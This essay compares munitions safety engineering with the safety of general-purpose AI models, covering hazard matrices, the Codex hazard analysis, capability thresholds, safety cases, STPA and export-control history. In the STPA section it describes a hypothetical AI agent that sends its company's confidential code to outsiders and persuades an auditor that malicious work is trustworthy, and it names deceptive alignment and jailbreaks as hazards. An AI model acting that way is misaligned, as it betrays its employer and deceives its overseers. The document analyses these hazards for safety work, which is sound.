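# Where the munitions safety precedent breaks down for general-purpose AI models

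## How munitions safety works and what it takes for granted

Munitions safety is the set of engineering and administrative practices that armed forces and arms makers use to keep munitions (ammunition, explosives and weapons such as bombs and missiles) from causing unintended harm. It covers a munition's whole life, including design, testing, storage, control over who may withdraw it from storage, firing, and disposal of whatever remains. In the United States, the central document is a Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-882E. Separate rule books govern storage and physical security.

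Most safety engineering deals with things that hurt people when they fail, such as a boiler that bursts. A munition also does harm when it works as designed. Its engineers have to keep its destructive capability, so they try to confine its use to the right place, time and people. This approach appeals to people who think about general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. A model that can find software flaws well enough to help defend a network can also help attack it, and a developer who removes that ability removes part of the product.

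Munitions safety depends on conditions that nearly always hold for a bomb or a shell, so engineers rarely need to mention them. How much AI developers can borrow from it depends on whether those conditions also hold for their models.

### Hazards, mishaps and risk in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, applies when a government contract calls for it. Its definitions and general requirements then bind the program, even if the contract names no specific task. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as current.

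The standard defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" resulting in death, injury, illness, damage or loss. The event is called a mishap, and its definition depends on the word "unintentional". In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the new definitions, Rodriguez (2012) explained that the drafters had added "unplanned" to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. They made one exception for environmental damage, which counts even when it results from a planned event.

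So a shell that detonates in a truck is a mishap, but the deaths it causes when it hits its target are not. The standard that is supposed to make munitions safe mostly excludes the harm they do when they work. Change 1 shifted this boundary a little. It added a definition of civilian harm from military operations and included mitigating that harm among the requirements a program may have to meet (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind the change called for features such as a pre-planned abort after launch and a scalable explosive yield. Hales does not list a new definition of mishap among the changes.

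The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025, and that offices had ended funding for the plan's data platform and lost or reassigned many of the staff. Work on the standard has continued separately. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, counted 62 gaps in the standard and described a successor, MIL-STD-882F, that would follow if the Department approved it.

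The definitions of a mishap cover only unintentional harm. When someone uses a model to write malicious software, the user means to do harm, so an engineer who applied the definitions literally would have no mishap to analyse. Armed forces deal with theft and misuse through physical security rules and the law of war. Anyone who proposes munitions safety as a precedent for AI therefore needs the security rules as well as the safety standard, and perhaps needs the security rules more.

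Under the standard, the program manager (the government official responsible for the system) and the contractor document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, list possible remedies, apply them, verify that they worked, obtain acceptance of the remaining risk, and continue monitoring for as long as the system exists. They record every hazard in a tracking system that both the government and the contractor can see.

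To assess a risk, engineers combine how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is. Severity has four categories. A Catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may send at least three people to hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal means lost work days, moderate environmental damage or at least $100,000, and Negligible anything below that. Probability runs from Frequent, for something likely to happen often in the life of an item, through Probable (several times), Occasional (sometime) and Remote (unlikely but possible) to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. The two scales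 meet in a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

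Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium risk, however rare the mishap, unless engineers eliminate the hazard. A mishap cannot be rated Eliminated on the basis of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment.

The same preference for physical change over good behaviour governs the choice of remedies. The Department of Defense ranks them in what it calls the system safety design order of precedence, from most to least effective:

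1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a design or material that does not have it.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that breaks the chain of events leading to the mishap.
4. Provide warning devices that detect the danger and alert people to it.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

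Engineers move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or not enough, and for Catastrophic and Critical hazards they should avoid relying on the fifth step alone. They do all of this "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". For a munition, the performance constraint rules out using the first step to eliminate the most important hazard, the explosive itself, because an explosive that cannot explode is useless.

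Some risk therefore remains, and before anyone is exposed to it, a named official must accept it by deciding in writing to go ahead. The higher the risk, the more senior the official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also concur. Under the previous edition of the standard, programs accepted "residual" risk once, at the end. According to Rodriguez, that idea was dropped because it encouraged programs to close a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it. Since a policy change in March 2007, each test, demonstration or fielding can require its own acceptance, and the decision goes back to the official if a mishap report reveals a higher risk.

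### One shell, from design to disposal

Munitions safety engineering includes fuze safety (keeping a detonator from arming early), insensitive munitions (explosives that resist accidental detonation) and use controls (locks or codes that stop an unauthorised person from firing a weapon). The rest of this section uses an ordinary artillery shell as its example.

The M795 is a 155mm high-explosive shell made by General Dynamics OTS. According to the company's data sheet, *High Explosive Artillery Projectile 155MM M795 HE* (2020), it weighs 103 pounds and holds 23.8 pounds of TNT or a newer explosive, IMX-101. The sheet's full list of targets is personnel, trucks, surveillance devices, supply points, command and communications installations, and mechanized and armored forces.

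Because the designers know what the shell is for and where it will travel, they can list what might set it off too soon: a fall, a fire, a bullet, another shell exploding beside it. The U.S. Army's *Army approves safer explosive to replace TNT* (2010) describes how engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey compared 23 formulas and chose IMX-101, which is as lethal as TNT but far less likely to explode when dropped, shot at or hit by a roadside bomb. The testing included firing rocket-propelled grenades at the new shells. Charlie Patel, an engineer on the program, said a TNT shell would have destroyed the vehicle and killed its driver, whereas the new filling burns quickly and the casing breaks into a few pieces. Slides from a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body, show that laboratory tests for friction, impact and static electricity came first,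 followed by tests with bullets, fragments and slow heating, and then a cost comparison. In the order of precedence, this was a design alteration. The hazard remains because the shell still has to explode, but an explosion at the wrong time is now less likely and less severe.

The fuze, which sets off the main charge, belongs to the third step. It has to stay inert until the shell is well clear of the gun. Army fuze engineers accept at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze will arm before launch, one in 10,000 that it will arm before leaving the barrel, and one in 1,000 that it will arm before reaching a safe distance, according to Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*. They reach such figures by making arming depend on two independent physical conditions, for example the jolt of firing and the spin of the shell. If both locks must fail, the probabilities multiply:

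P = A × B

Two locks that each fail once in a thousand give a joint failure once in a million. If either failure alone would be enough, the formula is

P = A + B − (A × B)

and the same two parts give about one in 500. The multiplication is valid only while nothing can defeat both locks together. Another NDIA presentation, on the current revision of the fuze standard, accordingly has at least two safety features that are independent of each other and designed to minimise failures from a common cause.

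Redington describes the resulting fault tree analysis, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, as "not concerned with functioning as intended". The analysis excludes the harm the weapon is meant to cause, much as the definition of a mishap does. Review boards then examine the design and insist on knowing in detail how the fuze works, so a manufacturer cannot keep the mechanism secret from them.

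Engineers place much less trust in software. Where a software-controlled trigger is too complex to analyse, Redington's method is to set its probability of failure at 100 percent and rely on a separate barrier with a low, known failure rate. The Department of Defense similarly acknowledges in MIL-STD-882E that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult at best to determine and cannot be derived from past data. So engineers grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how severe the possible mishap is, then use that grade to decide how deeply to inspect and test it. For software, which includes AI models, the munitions precedent is therefore less numerically precise than its reputation suggests.

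Once the shell leaves the factory, it goes into storage under the Department of Defense's explosives safety regulation, *DESR 6055.09* (2025), which sets rules for classifying items by hazard and deciding which may be stored together. Anthony Di Stasio, a project officer on the replacement program, said that because IMX-101 is less sensitive, the Army can put more shells in one magazine and keep them closer to its soldiers.

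Other rules are meant to keep the shell from being stolen. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5100.76* (2012), a manual on the physical security of arms and ammunition, covers inventory, secure transport, contractors' premises and disposal. The U.S. Army's *The Army Physical Security Program* (2019) shortened the interval between inspections of bulk ammunition stores from 24 months to 18 and set up a program to screen personnel for reliability. When a unit draws ammunition, the checks shift from the store to the people handling it. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5530.13D* includes personnel screening, training in accountability, and custody receipts that record who took the ammunition.

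The gun crew's training is a safety measure of the fifth and weakest kind, and it matters less than it otherwise would because the design of the fuze and the explosive filling has already removed most of the risk.

Some shells never explode. An older edition of the fuze standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires features that help bomb disposal teams make a fuze safe. It also requires an electrically fired fuze to lose its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or of the end of its arming life. Unfired shells eventually go to demilitarisation, where workers take them apart or destroy them. Until then, the program office collects mishap reports, and the owner can recall a faulty production lot.

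### Four assumptions

Little of this would work without four conditions.

Hazard analysis and qualification tests assume that a system has a fixed purpose. Engineers identify hazards by looking at the system's intended use and operating environment, and the Department of Defense defines a system as something organised "to perform a designated function within a stated environment". The results apply within an operating envelope, which is the set of stated uses, users and conditions for which someone has assessed the system's safety. The engineers at Picatinny could choose grenades and bullets as tests because they knew what a truckload of shells was likely to encounter. If an owner could later put the item to any new use, engineers could never finish the list of hazards, and passing the current tests would provide little evidence that later uses were safe.

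Storage rules, inventories and transport security depend on physical custody. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives (AA&E)* (2014) sets policy for items in the possession or custody of the Department and its contractors, and for foreign military sales. A shell is in one place at a time, so if someone takes one, the count comes out short. But a thief can copy a computer file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

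Issuing munitions and training people to use them depend on vetted users. A depot can refuse an unknown caller, and an instructor has to know whom to train. Procedures and training rank last in the order of precedence for safety measures because people forget and improvise, but even these weak measures require a roster of people under orders, whose superiors can discipline them.

Risk acceptance and recall depend on a single accountable owner. One organisation specifies the shell, pays for it, stores it, fires it and disposes of it. The official who accepts a risk can therefore also order a design change or recall a lot from the units that hold it. A clear owner does not guarantee action. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the steering committee for the civilian harm plan did not assign the offices primarily responsible for each action until December 2024, when the plan had less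 than a year left to run. Even so, the Inspector General knew whom to address its findings to.

Three of these conditions fail together, because an owner that loses custody of an item also loses the power to choose its users and to recall it. A fuze engineer would call this a common-cause failure and would not count the three as independent safeguards. A fixed purpose is a separate condition, since an armed force could have perfect custody of something whose uses nobody has fully listed.

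### Hosted and open-weight models

How a developer releases an AI model strongly affects which of the four conditions the model meets. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and the software to run it can use the model, given enough computing power.

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. The provider can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. It can also keep records of use, close an account, or replace the model quickly. Finally, it can offer restricted access, limiting a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, to users it has checked.

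The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Users can weaken or remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The developer cannot see what they do on their own machines, and it cannot withdraw the copies they already have, even if it stops offering the download.

The provider of a hosted model has one advantage over an ammunition depot. A gun crew fires its shells out of the depot's sight, but every use of a hosted model passes through the provider's own machines, where the provider can refuse it. However, the model's purpose is open, and the provider knows most users only by an email address and perhaps a payment card. Custody is also less secure than it seems. A thief might copy the weights. A competitor can reproduce part of the model's ability without the weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called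 distillation. A user can also get dangerous answers without the weights by using a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model so that its safeguards fail. Ownership is blurred as well, since many companies build products on a hosted model, and the provider may know little about what those products are for.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses custody of the model and can no longer vet users or recall copies. Responsibility spreads to everyone who runs or modifies a copy. The munitions precedent therefore applies partly to hosted models and much less to open-weight ones, and neither kind of model has the fixed purpose that munitions safety relies on.

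### Who invokes weapons precedents for AI, and who rejects them

People looking for a weapons precedent for AI mostly choose the atomic bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. OpenAI's leaders suggested an international oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attack on AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", with limits on exports of key inputs to countries that do not join. Several proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, and Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might prove no harder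 than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on such hardware. Hatz defends the comparison because it gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, warns them about schemes that failed, and makes radical options respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. They are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not justify copying a practice from it, which would require a close resemblance.

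The critics whom Hatz answers dispute that resemblance. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the research. Others add that AI develops quickly and unpredictably, or that governments and experts do not agree on how dangerous it is, whereas they largely agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. Some who use the analogy themselves also have doubts. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Three of these objections closely match the assumptions about purpose, custody and ownership. Hatz's summary of the critics does not cover vetted users, perhaps because a treaty between states has no customers to screen.

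Almost all of this argument is about nuclear weapons, and mostly about treaties, agencies and deterrence. Few writers have addressed munitions safety itself. Hatz searched for nuclear terms, so her count could not have included a literature on shells and fuzes. But even the works closest to engineering in her review drew their lessons on domestic safety rules from nuclear power stations, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance rather than munitions. Those fields deal with products that do harm when something goes wrong. The closest the review comes to munitions practice is "Permissive Action Links for AI", an idea Ding discusses that is named after the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Ding examined whether rival states could share such a device, and the nuclear cases were discouraging because the more complex the safety technology was, the more each side had to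 reveal about its own systems to pass it on.

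## A fixed purpose: applying a weapons hazard standard to OpenAI's code model

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI adapted the munitions standard, MIL-STD-882E, to a language model called Codex, and gives some of the results. Codex was a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public code so that it could write programs from English descriptions. Programmers used it through OpenAI's servers or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type.

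Codex is still a good test of the precedent, even though later models have passed the limits the team recorded, because its purpose, writing code, was close to fixed. If the method was hard to apply even to Codex, it should be harder to apply to a model that also drafts contracts and answers medical questions.

### What the OpenAI team kept and what it rewrote

The team kept the standard's basic structure. They listed hazards, gave each a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E, combined the two into a code such as 2B, proposed controls, and then rated each hazard again assuming the controls were in place. For each hazard, they also recorded a trigger, the likely effects and a way to verify that the control worked.

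An engineer who analyses a shell already knows what it can do and roughly how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities before listing the hazards, an order they admitted might seem counter-intuitive. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It wrote useful boilerplate for machine-learning programs. It failed whenever a task required several processes to run at once without interfering with each other, and it could not write programs that spanned several modules. The team used these results in place of the list of functions that a munitions engineer gets from the specification.

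The severity categories needed more work because the munitions standard bases them on deaths, injuries, environmental damage and dollars, and a code model can do damage that fits none of these. Khlaaf and colleagues defined four losses: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discriminatory harm; and consequential error, meaning mistakes of judgment that make people's lives worse. A system that screened loan applicants unfairly would cause discriminatory harm. A tool that claimed to detect criminality from someone's appearance would cause consequential error. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not count as a loss. The team added these losses to the severity table, dropped the dollar thresholds, and renamed the two lower categories Major and Minor.

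The new definitions also cover intended harm, which the standard's definition of a mishap leaves out. The Codex losses include cases where the model's output is a significant cause of one person harming another, and one sample hazard involves malicious states. This fills the most obvious gap in the munitions standard, but imprecisely. The Catastrophic category includes both death and direct harm, and the examples of direct harm include abusive text that causes someone to suffer, so on a literal reading an insult has the same severity as a fatal accident.

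Khlaaf and colleagues attached an instruction to each code, where the standard attaches a risk level. For every combination that the Department of Defense rates High, plus 3A, the instruction was to stop operations and fix the problem immediately. Upper management would decide on the next group and managers would review the one below it. Only Minor hazards of Occasional or lower probability needed no review. The paper gives three sample entries:

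| Hazard | Initial rating | Proposed controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious states or groups use Codex to help build aerospace or weapons systems | 1E | Rate limits; limits on generating nested and helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias, such as an application that assumes gender is binary | 2B | Usage policies; blocked completions; documentation; data curation | 2C |
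| Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with further bugs | 2B | Code-analysis tools; targeted training; documentation | 2C |

Two of these hazards started at 2B, which under the team's own rule meant stopping operations. Controls lowered their probability by one level, which made them a matter for upper management. The team did not measure that drop, and wrote that how far each control lowers a rating was still an open question. The weapons entry is also odd, because its controls lower the severity from Catastrophic to Major but leave the probability unchanged. A cap on the number of requests ought to make a weapons project slower or less likely without making a finished weapon less deadly.

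The team had little failure data for a new kind of product, so it judged the probabilities by choosing levels from the standard's verbal scale in light of the ability tests. It rated the weapons hazard Improbable because Codex could not yet write more than small, tightly specified pieces of code. That limit was a poor guide to how often people would try to use the model for weapons, and it would not last long. The team warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced and proposed continuous testing to track it.

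They also dropped the standard's design order of precedence and declined to rank their controls. They recommended making each risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle from British safety law that weighs the benefit of a control against its cost.

Codex descended from a general language model, and an adversarial prompt could draw it into open-ended conversation. As one of its controls, the team suggested that a developer could detect this by checking whether the output contained any code. Training had not limited Codex to its one advertised job, so the developer would have to enforce that purpose while the model was running.

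### The operating-envelope argument

A year later, the paper's lead author, Khlaaf (2023), criticised the method she had helped to design. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she still recommended building on MIL-STD-882E and reused the Codex severity categories with small changes. But she wrote that the Codex paper had left it unclear how to carry out such an assessment across many applications. Its headings for sources of hazard, such as "Application" and "System Design", were too general to help an analyst identify specific hazards.

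She argues that the severity and likelihood of a harm both depend on where a system operates and who uses it. Anyone who wants to show that a system is safe must therefore state those conditions. Nobody has stated them for a general-purpose model, and it has so many possible applications that evaluating its safety becomes, in her word, "intractable".

Her remedy comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which they intend the car to drive. Evidence that a car is safe on a highway in clear weather does not show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, and they have no standard method for approving vehicles in general.

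Khlaaf asks AI developers and their customers to define an operating envelope, which munitions engineers start with. The M795 shell has one because the Army ordered it for certain targets and certain guns, but a general-purpose model's envelope has to be defined after the model is built. She proposes defining it with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. An assessor works through the combinations. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data poorly represents some groups. An engineer can work out what to fix from an entry that specific, but not from "the model may encode bias".

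The argument is convincing for a product built on a model. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes can state its envelope, test within it and restrict its staff to that use. The argument is harder to apply to the provider of the underlying model, whose other customers use it for many different tasks. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, which gives 323 pairs before the assessor considers users, assets or parts of the system. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, even where the same risk recurs, because its source and consequences can differ. In her view it would be "contrary to established safety practices and unproductive" to assume that evaluators must first tackle every conceivable task. That is sensible advice about where to start, but a provider that has already released a model for all tasks would still not have assessed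 most of its uses.

An envelope is also less useful when nothing keeps the system inside it. The maker of a self-driving car can program it to refuse roads outside a mapped area, but a user can take a language model outside its envelope by typing a sentence. The Codex team's check for missing code shows how weak a barrier the developer has to rely on. People who mean harm will ignore a statement of intended use, so the envelope does little to limit what they can do with the model, although it still limits what the developer may claim about it.

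Another reason to think Khlaaf's conclusion is too strong, at least for individual hazards, is that a model that cannot do something at all cannot do it in any application. The Codex team did not need to know who might want to design a missile with Codex, or why, because Codex could not have done it. A finding that a model lacks an ability covers all 17 areas at once. It falls well short of showing that the model is safe, but it is useful evidence that does not require an operating envelope.

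### Rating what a model can do instead of what it is for

AI companies built much of their safety policy on this idea. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) describes their frameworks as sets of "if-then" commitments. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises to take certain protective measures if a model reaches it. In their 2024 and 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic used the term AI Safety Levels.

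*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI companies' thresholds with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for cars and industrial plant. Engineers assess a risk, work out how much a protective function must reduce it, and set a target for that function. Khlaaf describes this target as the probability that the function fails when it is needed. A car maker can look up what each level requires in an international standard, whereas AI companies commit to their thresholds voluntarily. The paper suggests that the field needs comparable industry standards.

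Thresholds give an AI developer something definite to test, which is one benefit of a fixed purpose. A developer with a list of dangerous capabilities can write tests for them without knowing what each customer wants.

However, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. The Codex team found that a single word in a prompt often decided whether the code was correct, so a failed test may mean only that the tester chose the wrong words. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to rely on safeguards instead. How well those work depends on who is using the model and for what, information that thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

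Thresholds for catastrophic capability also miss ordinary harm, such as the biased or buggy code a model produces when it does everyday work imperfectly. The Codex team rated both of these hazards 2B. Feakins and colleagues raise the same objection to a definition of catastrophic harm that begins at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal that a developer has given a model becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. According to Mylius, the companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways of identifying hazards, but describe no systematic method.

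### Safety cases and the history of a model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use. Feakins and colleagues use a definition from safety engineering that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so the definition already includes Khlaaf's envelope. British nuclear regulators introduced the practice in 1965, and AI researchers took it up seriously in 2024.

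Feakins and colleagues think that much was lost in the move to AI. They say AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only one step in showing that. They want the safety case for an AI model to cover its whole life, including the choice of training data, later training, restrictions on users, and monitoring after release.

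The two hazardous events in the worked example are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapons analysis starts with the training data, which contains too much text for a developer to remove all the relevant information. Training on human preferences makes dangerous answers less likely but does not prevent them all, so the developer adds further safeguards and records the remaining risk.

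This gives outsiders a recorded reason for each design decision that they can challenge, as munitions engineers' work to a specification does, but it does not supply the specification itself. The top-level goal in the example, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", names no application. Feakins and colleagues put a short list of outcomes to prevent where the intended use would normally go, and they concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events belong on such a list. Given their own definition of a safety case, a reader could fairly ask them to name the application.

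### Starting from losses

Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method already used in aviation, rail and defence that deliberately starts with outcomes. An analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps the control structure, showing which people, teams and programs give commands and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could become unsafe: it isn't given, it is given wrongly, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

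Mylius tried this on a hypothetical AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send the company's confidential code to outsiders. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then focused on the loss of intellectual property. One unsafe action was the responsible team's delay in shutting down the agent after it tried to send code out. He traced this delay to pressure to finish important research and to security staff who lacked the authority to overrule research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy. A search for broken components would probably miss both scenarios.

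The analysis found causes that an earlier safety case sketch for the same scenario had not made explicit. As Mylius acknowledges, the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison provides little evidence of how STPA would perform against another thorough method. There is somewhat better evidence from a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that trial examined the reliability of Google's services, not a general-purpose model.

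STPA is only partly an alternative to Khlaaf's approach, since she had called for such techniques alongside hazard analysis. Its advantage is that it starts from the outcomes people want to avoid, which are fewer and more stable than the uses they might find for a model. An analyst can work back from "confidential code leaves the company" without listing every task the agent might perform.

But an STPA analyst still needs a boundary and someone in control inside it. Mylius's agent has one employer, one kind of work and a known set of monitors, so in effect he defined an operating envelope for a deployment. An analysis of a public chatbot would have to cover far more, including the outside businesses that build on it. For a model that anyone can run privately, large parts of the system would have no controller who could give the right command. STPA also produces no probabilities. Mylius reasonably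 defends qualitative judgment because data on severe AI risks are sparse, but it leaves a developer unable to say how often a safeguard may fail.

### One in a million requests

Khlaaf did not supply those probabilities either. In 2023 she treated the likelihood of harm from AI systems as an open problem outside the scope of her paper. The best-known number in the munitions tradition, the standard's one-in-a-million threshold for an Improbable mishap, is not necessarily a substitute for the missing probabilities.

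McAllister and Turner's 2005 slides, *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, attribute the scale to a committee. The scale jumps from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels to go in steps of ten. McAllister and Turner write that the one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world and seemed "unapproachable".

A probability of this kind is also meaningless without a stated amount of exposure, such as missile firings, flight hours or the life of one item. In its guidance on the standard, the Department of Defense divides the number of mishaps by that exposure. The standard describes each probability level separately for a single item and for a fleet or inventory. A Remote mishap is unlikely in the life of one item, but over a fleet one "can reasonably be expected to occur". An Improbable mishap may never happen to a given item but is still possible somewhere in the fleet.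 Under the guidance, analysts should also define the fleet's size.

Some invented figures show why. Take a stock of one million shells, each with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident at some point in its life. The expected number of accidents is one, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

That is for the whole stock over its whole life. Now take an imaginary hosted model that answers 10 billion requests a day, and suppose that one request in a million leads to a harmful outcome:

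10,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 harmful outcomes a day

To bring this down to one a year, the provider would need a rate of about one in 3.65 trillion requests.

How bad the 10,000 outcomes are depends on the hazard. If they are flawed lines of code, reviewers will catch many of them. If each could contribute to a death, the rating depends on whether probability is measured per request or across all requests. Per request, the probability is at the upper limit of Improbable, and anything slightly lower would be rated 1E. Across all requests, the mishap is "continuously experienced", which is the standard's description of Frequent, so the rating becomes 1A. Under the Codex team's rules, a 1E risk is acceptable with management review, but a 1A risk requires operations to stop. The team's sample entries give a probability letter without stating whether it applies per request or across all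 requests.

Testing cannot easily establish such low rates. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3/n. Supporting a claim of one in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests, and one in 3.65 trillion takes about 11 trillion. The calculation holds only if the test requests resemble those users will send.

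Adversarial users break that condition. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause. A jailbreak is a cause that people can look for, repeat and share. The harmful rate per request is then a blend of two groups:

p = (1 − a) × r + a × s

Here a is the share of requests from people seeking a harmful result, s is the share of those requests that succeed, and r is the rate of harmful results from all other requests. With the same hypothetical 10 billion requests a day, and ignoring r, there are 10 harmful outcomes a day if one request in 10 million is an attack and one attack in 100 succeeds. If someone then posts a jailbreak that works half the time, the number rises to 500. If the post also attracts imitators, so that one request in 100,000 is an attack, it rises to 50,000. The weights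 have not changed, and every test the developer ran before release may have been accurate for the requests it covered.

A fuze has to withstand heat, shock and rough handling, and these hazards don't get worse because earlier fuzes survived them. But people trying to jailbreak a model adapt to its defences, so a failure rate from one month's traffic is weak evidence about the next. The provider of a hosted model can adapt too, because once its staff recognise a jailbreak, they can block it for every user at once. The failure rate then falls until someone finds another jailbreak.

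## Weapons that can be copied: encryption software and printable gun files under US export law

A provider can still repair a jailbroken model that runs on its own servers, but regulators have a harder problem when the dangerous item is information that anyone can copy and pass on. The US government faced this problem twice before AI models, with encryption software in the 1990s and, from 2013, with the design files for a plastic pistol.

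Encryption software and printable gun files both came under arms export law, which uses the word "munition" more broadly than safety engineers do. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president control exports of "defense articles". The State Department lists these in the United States Munitions List and enforces the list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Judge Davis explained in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that the list describes kinds of item by their attributes and does not name products. It also includes technical data, so a drawing of a weapon part can need an export licence just as the part does.

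### Encryption on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies had long relied on intercepting and deciphering foreign messages, and a State Department official argued in court that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. But the same software protected credit card numbers and private email, so a rule written for weapons also restricted a tool that ordinary people needed for their security.

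In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for exporting a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In 1995, while the case was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, and volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

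Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. Before publishing it, he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence (Judge Fletcher, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the code, a plain-English version of it and the academic paper describing the method. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

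Bernstein had noticed that the government controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. So he wrote Snuffle without its hash function. The code he submitted could not encrypt anything by itself, but anyone who added a publicly available hash function would have a working encryption program. Bernstein thought this made the legal distinction look absurd. It also exposed a general weakness in lists of controlled items, because people can assemble a controlled item from unlisted parts.

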